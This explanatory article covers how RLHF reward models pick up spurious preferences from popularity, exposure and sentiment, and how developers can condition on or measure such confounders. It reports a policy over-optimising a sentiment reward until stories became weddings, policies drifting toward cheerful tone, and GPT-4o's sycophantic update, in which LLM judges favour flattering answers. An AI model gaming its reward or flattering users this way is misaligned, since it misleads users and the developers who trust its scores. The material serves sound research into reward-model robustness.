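# Conditioning reward models on popularity, sentiment and other confounding attributes

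## How a reward model comes to prefer popular or positive text

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text. Developers train it on records of human judgement so that the score predicts what people will approve of. They then train a language model to write high-scoring text, or sample several of its outputs and keep the one with the highest score. In this role the language model is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

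Text can win approval for reasons other than its quality. A forum answer, for example, may also get votes because its author has a following or because it was posted an hour before the others. A reward model trained on those votes may learn to favor phrases that happen to be common in answers that were posted early or by popular authors, and the policy will then use those phrases far too often. One remedy is conditioning, in which the developer gives the reward model each training text along with its popularity, sentiment or some other attribute, so that the model can estimate the value of the text's other features with that attribute held fixed.

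An early episode at OpenAI suggests how far a policy can go to raise its score. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post, retells a story its author heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, staff accidentally trained a GPT policy too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. They tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, but whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the story got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the policy abandoned the story, produced a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. This anecdote about an early model is second-hand and told from memory, and no published samples or figures support it. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the behaviour further.

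A plausible explanation is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor, more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the best-scoring ending for any story. Here the developers had asked for positive text and got an exaggerated form of it. The problem is harder when developers ask only for text that people approve of, and the score unintentionally rewards positivity or signs of popularity as well.

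### From preference pairs to a score

The usual raw material is the preference pair: two texts for the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook of the field, sets out the standard recipe. The developer takes a language model and adds a small output layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to preferences. It supposes that every text has a hidden strength p, and that text 1 beats text 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e to the power r gives

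P(text 1 preferred to text 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the scores tie and about 0.88 when text 1 leads by 2. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity small on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen text scores 2 points higher than the rejected text, 0.69 when they tie, and 2.13 when the chosen text scores 2 points lower. Wrongly ranked pairs therefore account for most of the change in the model during training, and the model gives more weight to any feature of the text that helps it rank them correctly, whatever people's reasons for their choices.

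Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding any function of the prompt to the reward does not change the fit, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. If a question draws a huge audience and the audience lifts both answers by the same amount, the effect cancels. An author's following does not cancel, because the two answers have different authors. The audience's effect may not be simply additive, either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that effects of the prompt rarely are, and give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing.

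Once trained, the score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

average r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. In best-of-n sampling nobody retrains the policy: it produces n outputs, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Both procedures search for text with a high score, and Lambert describes the score as a proxy for the real objective at best.

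### Paid comparisons and votes

What else preferences reflect depends a good deal on where they come from. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, distinguish elicited judgements, where a researcher asks raters to compare items, from found judgements, where the researcher observes which items have already been rewarded.

Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset contains elicited preferences. Crowdworkers compared two responses from a language model and marked the better one, about 44,000 times for helpfulness and 42,000 times for harmlessness. The workers saw both responses, and because a model wrote them, neither had an author with a following.

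Votes are cheaper and far more plentiful. Askell and colleagues trained preference models on them in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, they scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its number of upvotes, rounding the result, and adding 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. On Reddit, they labelled the comment with more upvotes as the better one. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues scaled up to about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, each made of two answers to the same question with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

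These labels carry useful information, so developers have reason to keep them. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, WorldPM's StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. An established open reward model scored 89.8. But a vote count also depends on how many people saw the answer. An answer posted a week ago has had more chances to collect votes than one posted this morning, so it can have more votes even if its text is no better.

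The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit, correct for how long each comment was visible. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment counts as preferred only if it got more votes without having been visible for longer. This doesn't correct for the author's popularity. A newer comment by a well-known user can still get more votes than an older one by a stranger because of who wrote it, and the label counts this as a preference for the comment itself.

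### Attributes, confounders and spurious preferences

Here, an attribute is any measurable property of a text or its circumstances. Context attributes, such as posting time, community, position on the page and the author's following, lie outside the text. Spangher and colleagues screen for these, and their example of a signal external to the text is the time of day of a post. Content attributes, such as length, sentiment and formatting, can be read from the text itself. Popularity is therefore a context attribute, while positivity is a content attribute. This matters in practice because a developer can compute the sentiment of any new text, but text a policy has just written has no posting time or audience.

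A confounder affects the recorded preference and also correlates with features of the text, so those features get credit for its effect. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, users rate a system's answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, which they like because they are experts. Lay users might well dislike the jargon, but they ask simpler questions and seldom see any. A reward model fitted to the pooled ratings, with no record of who gave them, learns the experts' preference for jargon as if all users shared it. When the preferences come from votes, exposure can be a confounder in the same way as expertise in this example.

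A reward model has a spurious preference when it rewards a feature that people did not value in itself but that accompanied their approval. Not every unwelcome preference is spurious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI had changed several things at once and blames the combination, so the case does not show what effect the ratings had on their own. If they did contribute, it was probably because users really did approve of agreement in the moment, in which case telling the reward model the size of an audience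 would not have helped.

### A worked example

Take two answers to the same question, and let Δq be the difference between them in quality, Δe the difference in exposure (how many people saw each) and Δt the difference in cheerfulness of tone. Suppose the gap in votes is

Δq + 0.8Δe.

Tone has no effect of its own. All three differences have a variance of 1, and quality is independent of the other two. But tone and exposure have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because writers with large followings on this forum tend to write cheerfully.

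Now fit a linear model to the vote gap from the text alone, and assume generously that the text reveals quality and tone exactly. Quality gets its proper coefficient of 1. Tone gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, since each unit of tone brings half a unit of exposure with it on average, and each unit of exposure is worth 0.8 votes. Give the model exposure as a further input and it assigns 0.8 to exposure and 0 to tone. (A noisy record of exposure would leave part of the 0.4 with tone.)

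This is a least-squares simplification. A real reward model learns from which answer won, using the logistic function. The coefficients are then on a different scale, and leaving out exposure changes the coefficient on quality as well as the one on tone. The mechanism is the same, and if the logistic model is correct, the coefficient on tone still drops to zero once the model includes exposure.

Giving tone a weight of 0.4 improves the prediction of votes, so the weight is not a fitting error. Quality alone accounts for 61% of the variance in the vote gap (1 out of 1.64), and quality and tone together account for 71%. A developer who chooses reward models by how well they predict new votes will therefore choose the one that rewards cheerfulness, which is the right choice by that test.

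More votes would not change this, because even an infinitely large dataset would give 0.4. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that more data or a larger model can reduce some of a reward model's error, but not the part that comes from spurious correlations in the labels.

The WorldPM results look at first like a counterexample. The model's predictions correlated more strongly with which answer was longer than the votes did, but this correlation weakened as the training data and the model grew. Very early in training, the model picked the winner in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Its accuracy on the first group then held roughly steady, while its accuracy on the second rose.

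That evidence is about length and formatting, and it doesn't measure popularity. It also fits the argument better than it seems to, because the extra data reduced the amount by which the model's correlation with those features exceeded the correlation in the votes. A model that predicted every vote correctly would have the same correlation with length as the votes, including any part due to a confounder.

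This would be harmless in a predictor of votes, but it does harm when a policy can change tone without changing exposure. Suppose the quality (q) and cheerfulness (t) of a policy's outputs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer runs best-of-16 on the score q + 0.4t. The winning output is on average 1.64 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.66 above it in cheerfulness. Selecting on quality alone would have given 1.77 and 0. The loss in quality is slight, but a reader would notice the shift in tone over a few dozen answers.

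Reinforcement learning can go further. With the same score and the KL penalty above, the best policy raises average quality by 1/β and average cheerfulness by 0.4/β, and both grow without limit as β falls. Real quality surely has a limit, because a correct answer can only be made so much more correct. There is nearly always room for another cheerful phrase, so a policy under strong pressure may end up making most of its later gains on tone. The wedding parties look like an extreme case of something similar.

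Research on recommender systems encountered the same problem earlier. The survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a method that treats an item's popularity as a confounder between the item's attributes and its ratings, and includes popularity explicitly when fitting the model to explain away the spurious part of that relationship. This is an analogy, since those systems rank existing items rather than write new ones, but conditioning a reward model takes the same approach. The model is given exposure during training, then scores new text with exposure held at one fixed value, so that in the example only quality distinguishes one text from another.

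The aim is to stop rewarding text features for standing in for the attribute while still rewarding what people value, but the same feature can do both. If the example is changed so that readers like a cheerful tone a little, the vote gap becomes Δq + 0.8Δe + 0.2Δt. The model that uses only the text now gives tone a weight of 0.6, while the model that also uses exposure gives it 0.2, which is what tone is worth to readers. Making the score ignore tone altogether would be cruder. *Beyond Reward Hacking* pursues a similar goal, a reward that stays the same when the spurious factor changes, which suits a factor that nobody values. Applied to tone here, it would remove the 0.2 that readers value along with the 0.4 that stands in for exposure.

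## Deciding which attributes to control for

Unlike the worked example, a table of votes doesn't show what caused what. *Good & Bad Controls* (Stansbury, 2024) describes the textbook problem. If Z causes both X and Y, then X and Y are associated, but the association disappears when an analyst compares only cases with the same Z. The same thing happens if X causes Z and Z causes Y. Controlling for Z removes a false association in the first case but hides a real effect in the second.

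The developer therefore must draw the causal diagram before choosing controls. For paid comparisons, the review *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt as the context or confounder, the pair of responses as the treatment and the recorded preference as the outcome. For votes, the diagram must also include how many people saw each text and what the site displayed beside it. The developer can then sort most attributes by asking three questions.

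1. Did readers' response to the text help to produce the attribute? If so, don't hold it fixed.
2. If not, would votes change if someone altered the attribute and nothing else? If they wouldn't, give it no credit.
3. If they would, is it because readers value the attribute? If so, keep at least part of its effect. If it only brings the text more viewers or a better place on the page, control for it.

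### Four causal roles

Exposure that raises votes regardless of merit is the clearest case for control:

author's following → exposure → votes
author's following → cheerful tone

This is the situation in the worked example. Giving the model follower counts instead of exposure would also stop it from crediting tone, which is useful where a site publishes follower counts but not view counts.

Some features have no effect on votes at all and merely accompany something that does:

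experience → correct answer → votes
experience → site slang

Suppose that long-standing members of a forum give better answers and also use more of its slang, but that deleting the slang wouldn't change the votes. Because reward models can't judge correctness perfectly, they use the slang as a clue. This works for ranking members' answers, but a policy can learn the slang without the experience that makes those answers better. Conditioning on the amount of slang removes the reward for using it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out any real cause of people's preferences will bias the estimated effects of the others, so it also helps to give the model better evidence of correctness.

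Warmth in a condolence letter is different, because it is part of what the reader wants:

considerate wording → warmth → approval → votes

A reward model that controls for warmth can't reward considerate wording for making a letter warm, though it can still reward the letter for getting the names right. Economists call a variable that damages an estimate this way a "bad control". Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) complain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that standard econometrics texts evade or mishandle the problem.

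Whether to control for an attribute can depend on the request. Warmth matters much less in a bug report than in a letter, so a developer might reward it in letters and control for it in technical answers. Where warmth is both valued and a proxy for exposure, the reward model should keep only part of the weight it gives to warmth, and the developer has to estimate how much.

The developer also has to decide whether to reward agreement if users really do approve of it, as they perhaps did in the GPT-4o episode. The diagram doesn't settle this, so a developer who doesn't want to reward agreement has to make that an explicit policy.

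The last role belongs to consequences of quality, such as the final vote count:

quality → final score ← exposure

Suppose an answer's final score is its quality plus its exposure. Answer A has quality 3 and exposure 1, so it scores 4. Answer B has quality 1 and exposure 5, so it scores 6. If the model gets exposure as an input, it has to predict only the remaining 3 points for A and 1 point for B from the text, so it learns to rate A's text 2 points higher than B's.

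If the developer gives the model the final score instead, the model can predict 4 from 4 and 6 from 6 without using the text, so the final score gets a weight of 1 and the text a weight of 0. When the developer later scores both answers with the final score held at 5, both get 5. Training on preference pairs fails in the same way, since the label only records which final score was higher. Adding exposure as another input would not help, because the final score already predicts the target perfectly.

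A developer would probably notice a model that was perfect in training and useless afterwards, but weaker versions of the mistake are easier to miss. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of research on the site, reports that a post's score rises on average in proportion to the size of the discussion below it. A developer might control for the number of replies as a measure of audience size, but readers reply partly because of what the post says, so holding that number fixed removes some of the differences in quality that the model should learn.

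"Popularity" has to be split into exposure before the vote, which is a candidate for control, and approval after it, which the model should predict.

### How visible popularity changes votes

The split is hard to make because, on most sites, a text's exposure isn't settled when its author posts it. Early votes affect what later voters see, and several randomized experiments have measured the result.

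Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, the site assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero.

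In the first experiment every participant saw the songs in a random order, so the visible download counts were the only difference between the groups. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In the second experiment the worlds listed the songs in order of downloads, and both effects were larger. That increase is harder to interpret because the page layout had also changed and the share of women among participants had risen from 36% to 74%, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment mattered much.

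Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

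Song downloads differ from votes on text. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) experimented with comments on a real news-aggregation site over five months. Of 101,281 comments, they gave 4,049 an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote at the moment of posting, and left the rest alone, according to NoCamels' *New study shows that online decision making is easily manipulated* (2013). Because they chose the comments at random, the groups should have been equally good on average. An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25%, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. An artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough corrective up-votes to cancel them.

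The extra vote changed at least some people's opinions, rather than only attracting more voters or people more inclined to up-vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the work, reports that the treated comments did attract more voting. But he and his co-authors found little sign that different kinds of people voted, and the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users. Controlling only for how many people viewed a comment would therefore miss the change in opinion.

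The researchers detected herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The experiment had only about 4,000 up-voted comments spread over seven topics, so it may have missed smaller effects, and the IT result doesn't establish that votes on technical answers are free of herding.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar trial on Reddit, where votes also affect position. A program randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, and recorded its score four days later. Excluding the artificial vote, up-voted posts scored 11% higher on average than untouched ones, and down-voted posts scored 5% lower. A few very high scores dominate these averages, but rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to them, also found differences. In a parallel trial on comments,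 a down-vote cut the average final score by 37%, while an up-vote had no significant effect on the average.

Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to visibility, since an up-vote moves a post up the page and most votes on Reddit are up-votes. They note that the site in the 2013 experiment ordered comments by recency, so an extra vote there changed the displayed number without moving the comment up. Votes can therefore influence later votes through both position and the displayed number.

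A site can remove these influences by hiding scores until people have voted and by shuffling the order, so some researchers define quality as the score a text would get under random ranking. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings, though it may also show readers a lot of dull material. Developers who use existing votes can rarely control how the texts were displayed to voters.

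### Selection effects

The score that each voter saw plainly changed votes, which is a reason to give it to the model. But that score is also a product of earlier votes, and so of quality. Statisticians call a variable that two others both influence a collider. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) explain in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* that conditioning on a collider, or on something it influences, creates a spurious association between its causes.

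Selecting data can have the same effect as adding a control, which is why Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, describe selection bias as a problem of conditioning on a collider. For example, a forum might have 400 posts, with 100 in each combination of good or poor quality and wide or little exposure, so that quality and exposure are unrelated. Its front page shows the 300 posts that are good, widely seen, or both.

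Half of the 200 widely seen posts on the front page are good. The other 100 front-page posts were not widely seen, and all of them are good, because only quality could have got them there. Among front-page posts, exposure therefore looks like a sign of poor quality, although it is unrelated to quality on the forum as a whole.

The false association spreads to the text. Suppose that three quarters of the widely seen posts are cheerful, but only a quarter of the others. The front page then has 175 cheerful posts, of which 100 are good (57%), and 125 plain ones, of which 100 are good (80%). Across all 400 posts, half of each kind are good. A reward model trained only on front-page posts will therefore learn to penalize cheerfulness, even if the ratings are accurate. Giving the model each post's exposure removes the penalty in this example, because cheerful and plain posts with the same exposure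 are equally likely to be good. Sampling from all posts, rather than only those selected for the front page, would also work.

Discarding everything that failed to become popular also loses good material. Medvedev and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links on first submission.

Now return to the displayed score. Suppose that quality has a part that the reward model can read from the text and a hidden part, such as whether a piece of code runs. These two parts and exposure each have a variance of 1 and are independent of one another. Tone also has a variance of 1, has no effect of its own, and has a correlation of 0.5 with exposure. An answer's score after an hour is readable quality + hidden quality + exposure. Its later votes are readable quality + hidden quality + the score after an hour. A linear model of the later votes gives these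 weights:

| Inputs | Weight on readable quality | Weight on tone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Text and exposure | 2 | 0 |
| Text and score after an hour | 0.43 | −0.29 |

Without controls, the model overvalues cheerfulness. Controlling for the early score makes it penalize cheerfulness instead, and the error grows relative to the weight on readable quality. If two answers have the same early score and readable quality, more of the cheerful one's score probably comes from exposure and less from hidden quality. The model also gives readable quality less weight, because at a given early score, a better-looking text probably has less hidden quality.

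So the best controls are parts of exposure that earlier votes did not produce, such as the hour of posting or a position the site assigned at random. But controlling for a variable that was fixed in advance can still introduce bias. The online statistics text *Controls* describes M-bias, in which a variable measured beforehand is a collider. For example, cheerful people and experts might both be more likely to fill in their profiles. If the profile has no effect on votes, controlling for it doesn't help, and it makes cheerful authors with full profiles look less expert than they are.

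### Common attributes and their usual roles

Research on Reddit shows why some attributes, such as an author's record, are hard to classify. Medvedev and colleagues describe a study by Hessel and co-workers, who compared posts submitted to the same community very close together in time and found that the author's earlier successes helped predict which post did better. A study of comments by Horne and co-workers found that high-ranking authors had no advantage, or even a slight disadvantage. Reddit users follow communities rather than people, so an author's reputation may matter more elsewhere. An author's record may also reflect skill, in which case controlling for it removes part of the difference in quality between authors. The record is also often missing, because about a quarter of the Reddit data comes from accounts that no longer exist.

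Community affects how people receive the same material. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec studied images that users had submitted to Reddit about eight times each, and found that success depended on the community as well as the image. Titles did better when they used the community's own vocabulary and had suitable sentiment. Some of that advantage may come from fitting the audience, which is part of writing well, so a developer should compare texts within a community without assuming that every community wants the same style.

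The roles below are judgements based on the causal diagrams, and a developer should check them against the particular dataset.

| Attribute | Usual role and treatment | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Posting time | Changes exposure; control for it | Later answers may be better because their authors took longer or read the earlier ones |
| Community | Changes the audience and its habits; control for it | Tastes differ, so the value of a tone or style may differ too |
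| Author's following | Changes exposure; control for it | A following may partly reflect skill |
| Position | Changes exposure; control for it if the site assigned it at random | Where votes decide the ranking, position is partly a consequence of quality |
| Length | Often accompanies approval without causing it; give no credit for length itself | Some questions need a long answer, and some readers want a short one |
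| Sentiment | Depends on the request; keep it where readers value warmth, otherwise hold it fixed | A cheerful tone may be welcome and also stand in for exposure |
| Emoji | Usually a habit of certain authors or communities; give no credit | In casual conversation they can convey warmth that readers want |
| Agreement with the user | Often causes real approval; decide as a matter of policy whether to reward it | The user may be right, so penalizing all agreement would penalize correct answers |

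## Measuring how far labels and rewards depend on an attribute

A developer who suspects an attribute needs to find out whether it predicts the human labels and whether the trained reward model responds to it more than people do. The two answers can differ. In the worked example, the votes depended on exposure, and the reward model learned from them to reward cheerfulness. But a reward model can also exaggerate a pattern that is weak in the labels, and conditioning it on exposure would not obviously correct that.

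### How well an attribute predicts the labels

The simplest way to measure this dependence is to predict the labels from the attribute alone and compare the result with that of a model given the text. Developers usually make the comparison using AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

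Spangher and colleagues ran checks of this kind while building CreativePreferences, a collection of 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism, fiction and jokes. The judgements range from readers' votes to editors' selections and patent decisions. For StackExchange's mathematics site, they compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question. The earlier answer won 67.3% of the time, and 76.4% of the time when the scores differed by at least five. The longer answer won only 52.9% of the time, so posting time deserves attention before length on this site. These figures don't separate the effect of exposure from the quality of the early answers, since the best mathematicians may also be the quickest to answer.

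When the texts answer different questions, the question itself can be a confounder. In one version of the mathematics data, a model that read only the question predicted whether an answer had done well with an AUC of 0.650. A model that read only the answer got 0.658, so it was hard to tell whether the answers' text added any information. The researchers then rebalanced the data so that questions from the same period with similar prospects supplied equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful answers. The question-only AUC fell to 0.469 and the answer-only AUC to 0.621. The gap between them, which is the evidence that the answers' text is informative, grew from 0.009 to 0.152.

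Even in the rebalanced data, words such as "edit" and "added" still distinguished successful answers, because authors had inserted them after the votes came in. Like the reply counts discussed earlier, these words are a consequence of approval, and a reward model could learn to reward them.

Sometimes context predicts the label better than the text does. For US patent applications, the examiner's leniency, estimated from that examiner's other decisions, predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.681, compared with about 0.655 for simple text models. Spangher and colleagues warn that the leniency measure comes partly from outcomes. On the Art of Problem Solving forum, where users thank one another for solutions, a model that used only circumstances, such as the post's age, its place in the thread and the topic's number of views, explained 52% of the variance in the logarithm of thanks. This is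 fairly direct evidence that exposure matters to popularity, but good solutions may also attract views, so some of the 52% may reflect quality.

### Screening a long list of predictors

Those checks all start with a specific suspected confounder. Spangher and colleagues also used language models to propose many features that might predict each label, then screened the features in three ways.

Researchers use channel tests to look for traces of context attributes. In one, they scramble the text and check whether the model can still predict the outcome. In another, they inspect the most predictive words and phrases for obvious artefacts.

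Path tests check whether a feature predicts success only because it accompanies something else. For example, if horror prompts draw more first-person stories and more upvotes, first-person narration will predict upvotes across the whole collection. If it doesn't predict them among horror stories alone, it did so across the collection only because it was more common in horror.

Finally, a language model audits each feature, judging whether it reflects the quality of the work or the item's selection or context.

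To test the screening, the researchers planted artefacts in the joke data. They added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and in another trial they resampled the jokes so that era predicted success. The screening detected these artefacts every time. But the footnote mark was an obvious signal, since it predicts success on its own with an AUC of 0.70. A slightly more cheerful tone among well-known authors would be much harder to detect, and the model audit is limited by how well the language model judges quality.

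Once they had identified the spurious variables, Spangher and colleagues corrected for them in three ways:

- **Stratify.** If a spurious feature was present in more than 60% of the data, they fitted the models separately within its levels, for instance within each tenth of the range of lengths.
- **Strip.** They deleted surface features that were easy to remove, such as signatures, web links and notices from bots.
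- **Residualize.** For the remaining variables, they subtracted from each model's score the part that those variables could predict.

The researchers report the effect for upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where users write stories in response to prompts. Before they controlled for any spurious variables, the model given the full text had an AUC of 0.79. Controlling for 70 of these variables lowered the AUC by 0.05, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.73 as they controlled for more. By that estimate, about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing came from features they judged spurious.

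Controlling for a variable changes what the model predicts, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, so 0.73 is not a cleaner measurement of the same thing. After they stratify by genre, for example, the model predicts which horror stories readers prefer to other horror stories, and no longer captures their preference for horror over romance. That may suit a developer whose policy will write to a given prompt, but stratifying by genre would be a mistake if the policy also had to choose the genre.

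### Regressing scores on features

To find out what the reward model does with an attribute, a developer can score many texts, label their features and fit a regression:

score = effect of the prompt + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + … + error.

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the prompt and the other listed features stay the same. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three general datasets of answers and summaries, and the other on those plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 of those comparisons for 19 features. The training was meant to instil two of these features, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including sentiment and eloquence, were possible side effects.

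Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the first model but raised it by 2.09 in the second, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Positive sentiment was among the five features that contributed most to the second model's scores, alongside harmlessness, protecting privacy, helpfulness and eloquence.

This shows that the model rewards positive text, but people may like positive text just as much. Running the same analysis on the human choices would test this. A fair comparison uses the model's predicted probabilities instead of its picks. If people choose the more cheerful of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, an accurate reward model will give the cheerful answer a probability of 0.55 in every such pair. It will then *pick* the cheerful answer 100% of the time, even though its probabilities match people's choices.

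Sentiment is also hard to label. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel a random 1% of the data. The original labels and the two new sets largely agreed on harmlessness and coherence. They agreed poorly on sentiment and eloquence, where some sets were entirely uncorrelated. Another labeller might therefore have produced a different sentiment result.

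Random mistakes in the attribute labels make an effect look smaller. If half the texts are really positive and a classifier mislabels 20% of each kind at random, a true difference of 1 point will appear as 0.6 points. Some of the missing effect can then be wrongly attributed to correlated features, such as eloquence. Systematic mistakes can also make an effect appear where none exists. For example, if a classifier labels polite refusals as positive, any effect of refusing on the reward would look like an effect of sentiment.

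### Rewriting one attribute

No matter how many features a developer includes in a regression, the texts being compared still differ in other ways. Counterfactual rewriting avoids much of this problem. The developer changes one attribute of a text, tries to keep everything else the same, and measures the change in score.

Revel and colleagues tried a loose version. They had Mistral 7B reword a random 1% of their comparisons, changing only vocabulary and grammar, and kept the cases where the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model had agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs, and after the rewording it agreed in 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred text had become less positive, the odds that a correct ranking turned into a wrong one were 1.13 times as high. When the rejected text had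 become more positive, they were 1.12 times as high. (The article's prose has "chosen" in the second case too, but the coefficient is the one for rejected texts.)

These effects are small and rely on the same unstable sentiment labels. The change in sentiment was also an unrequested by-product of the rewording, so anything else that changed in the same texts could have contributed to the effects.

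When a language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it may also fix typos or smooth out the phrasing, and a reward model may score the answer higher for those changes, whatever happens to the target attribute. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by rewriting twice. To test jargon, the first rewrite adds jargon to the original answer, and the second takes it out again. The developer then compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so that the language model has rewritten both texts being compared.

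In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used this protocol to test five suspected biases: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to make 100 pairs of answers for each bias. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used technical questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid workers for four of the biases and the researchers themselves for vagueness.

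They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preferences. Averaged over the five biases, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The table gives their preferences and the effect of the retraining described below.

| Bias | How often the reward models favored the exaggerated version | How often people did | Change in disagreement after retraining, in percentage points (95% interval) |
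|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly less than people | about 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The gaps for length, jargon and vagueness are the main finding. The difference between picks and probabilities could exaggerate a preference that people have, but it doesn't explain these gaps, because most people preferred the other version. This difference matters more for a second result. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs, and these models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A judge that always picked the answer it slightly preferred could produce part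 of that gap.

The disagreement rates for individual pairs are less reliable than the overall preferences, because the human judges often disagreed with one another. The agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The human judges scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so the majority verdict on a given pair was close to chance for those two attributes. They agreed more on jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%). The reward models favored the flattering answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, a high figure that is to be expected when the verdicts are so noisy. The 26-point gap for length is more reliable, because random verdicts would have pulled the human figure towards 50% and it was 33.7%.

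Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the biases in the labels of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But in the edited pairs, where the rest of the answer was supposed to stay the same, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. One would expect this if jargon had accompanied good answers in the training data without making them good. Across all five biases, the feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices in the edited pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

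Another explanation is that the edited jargon was worse than natural jargon. In the researchers' example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Few people write like that, and the second rewrite widens the gap because it is meant to use language a non-expert would understand. So the test may reveal more about how a reward model handles extreme jargon than about the effect of an ordinary technical term.

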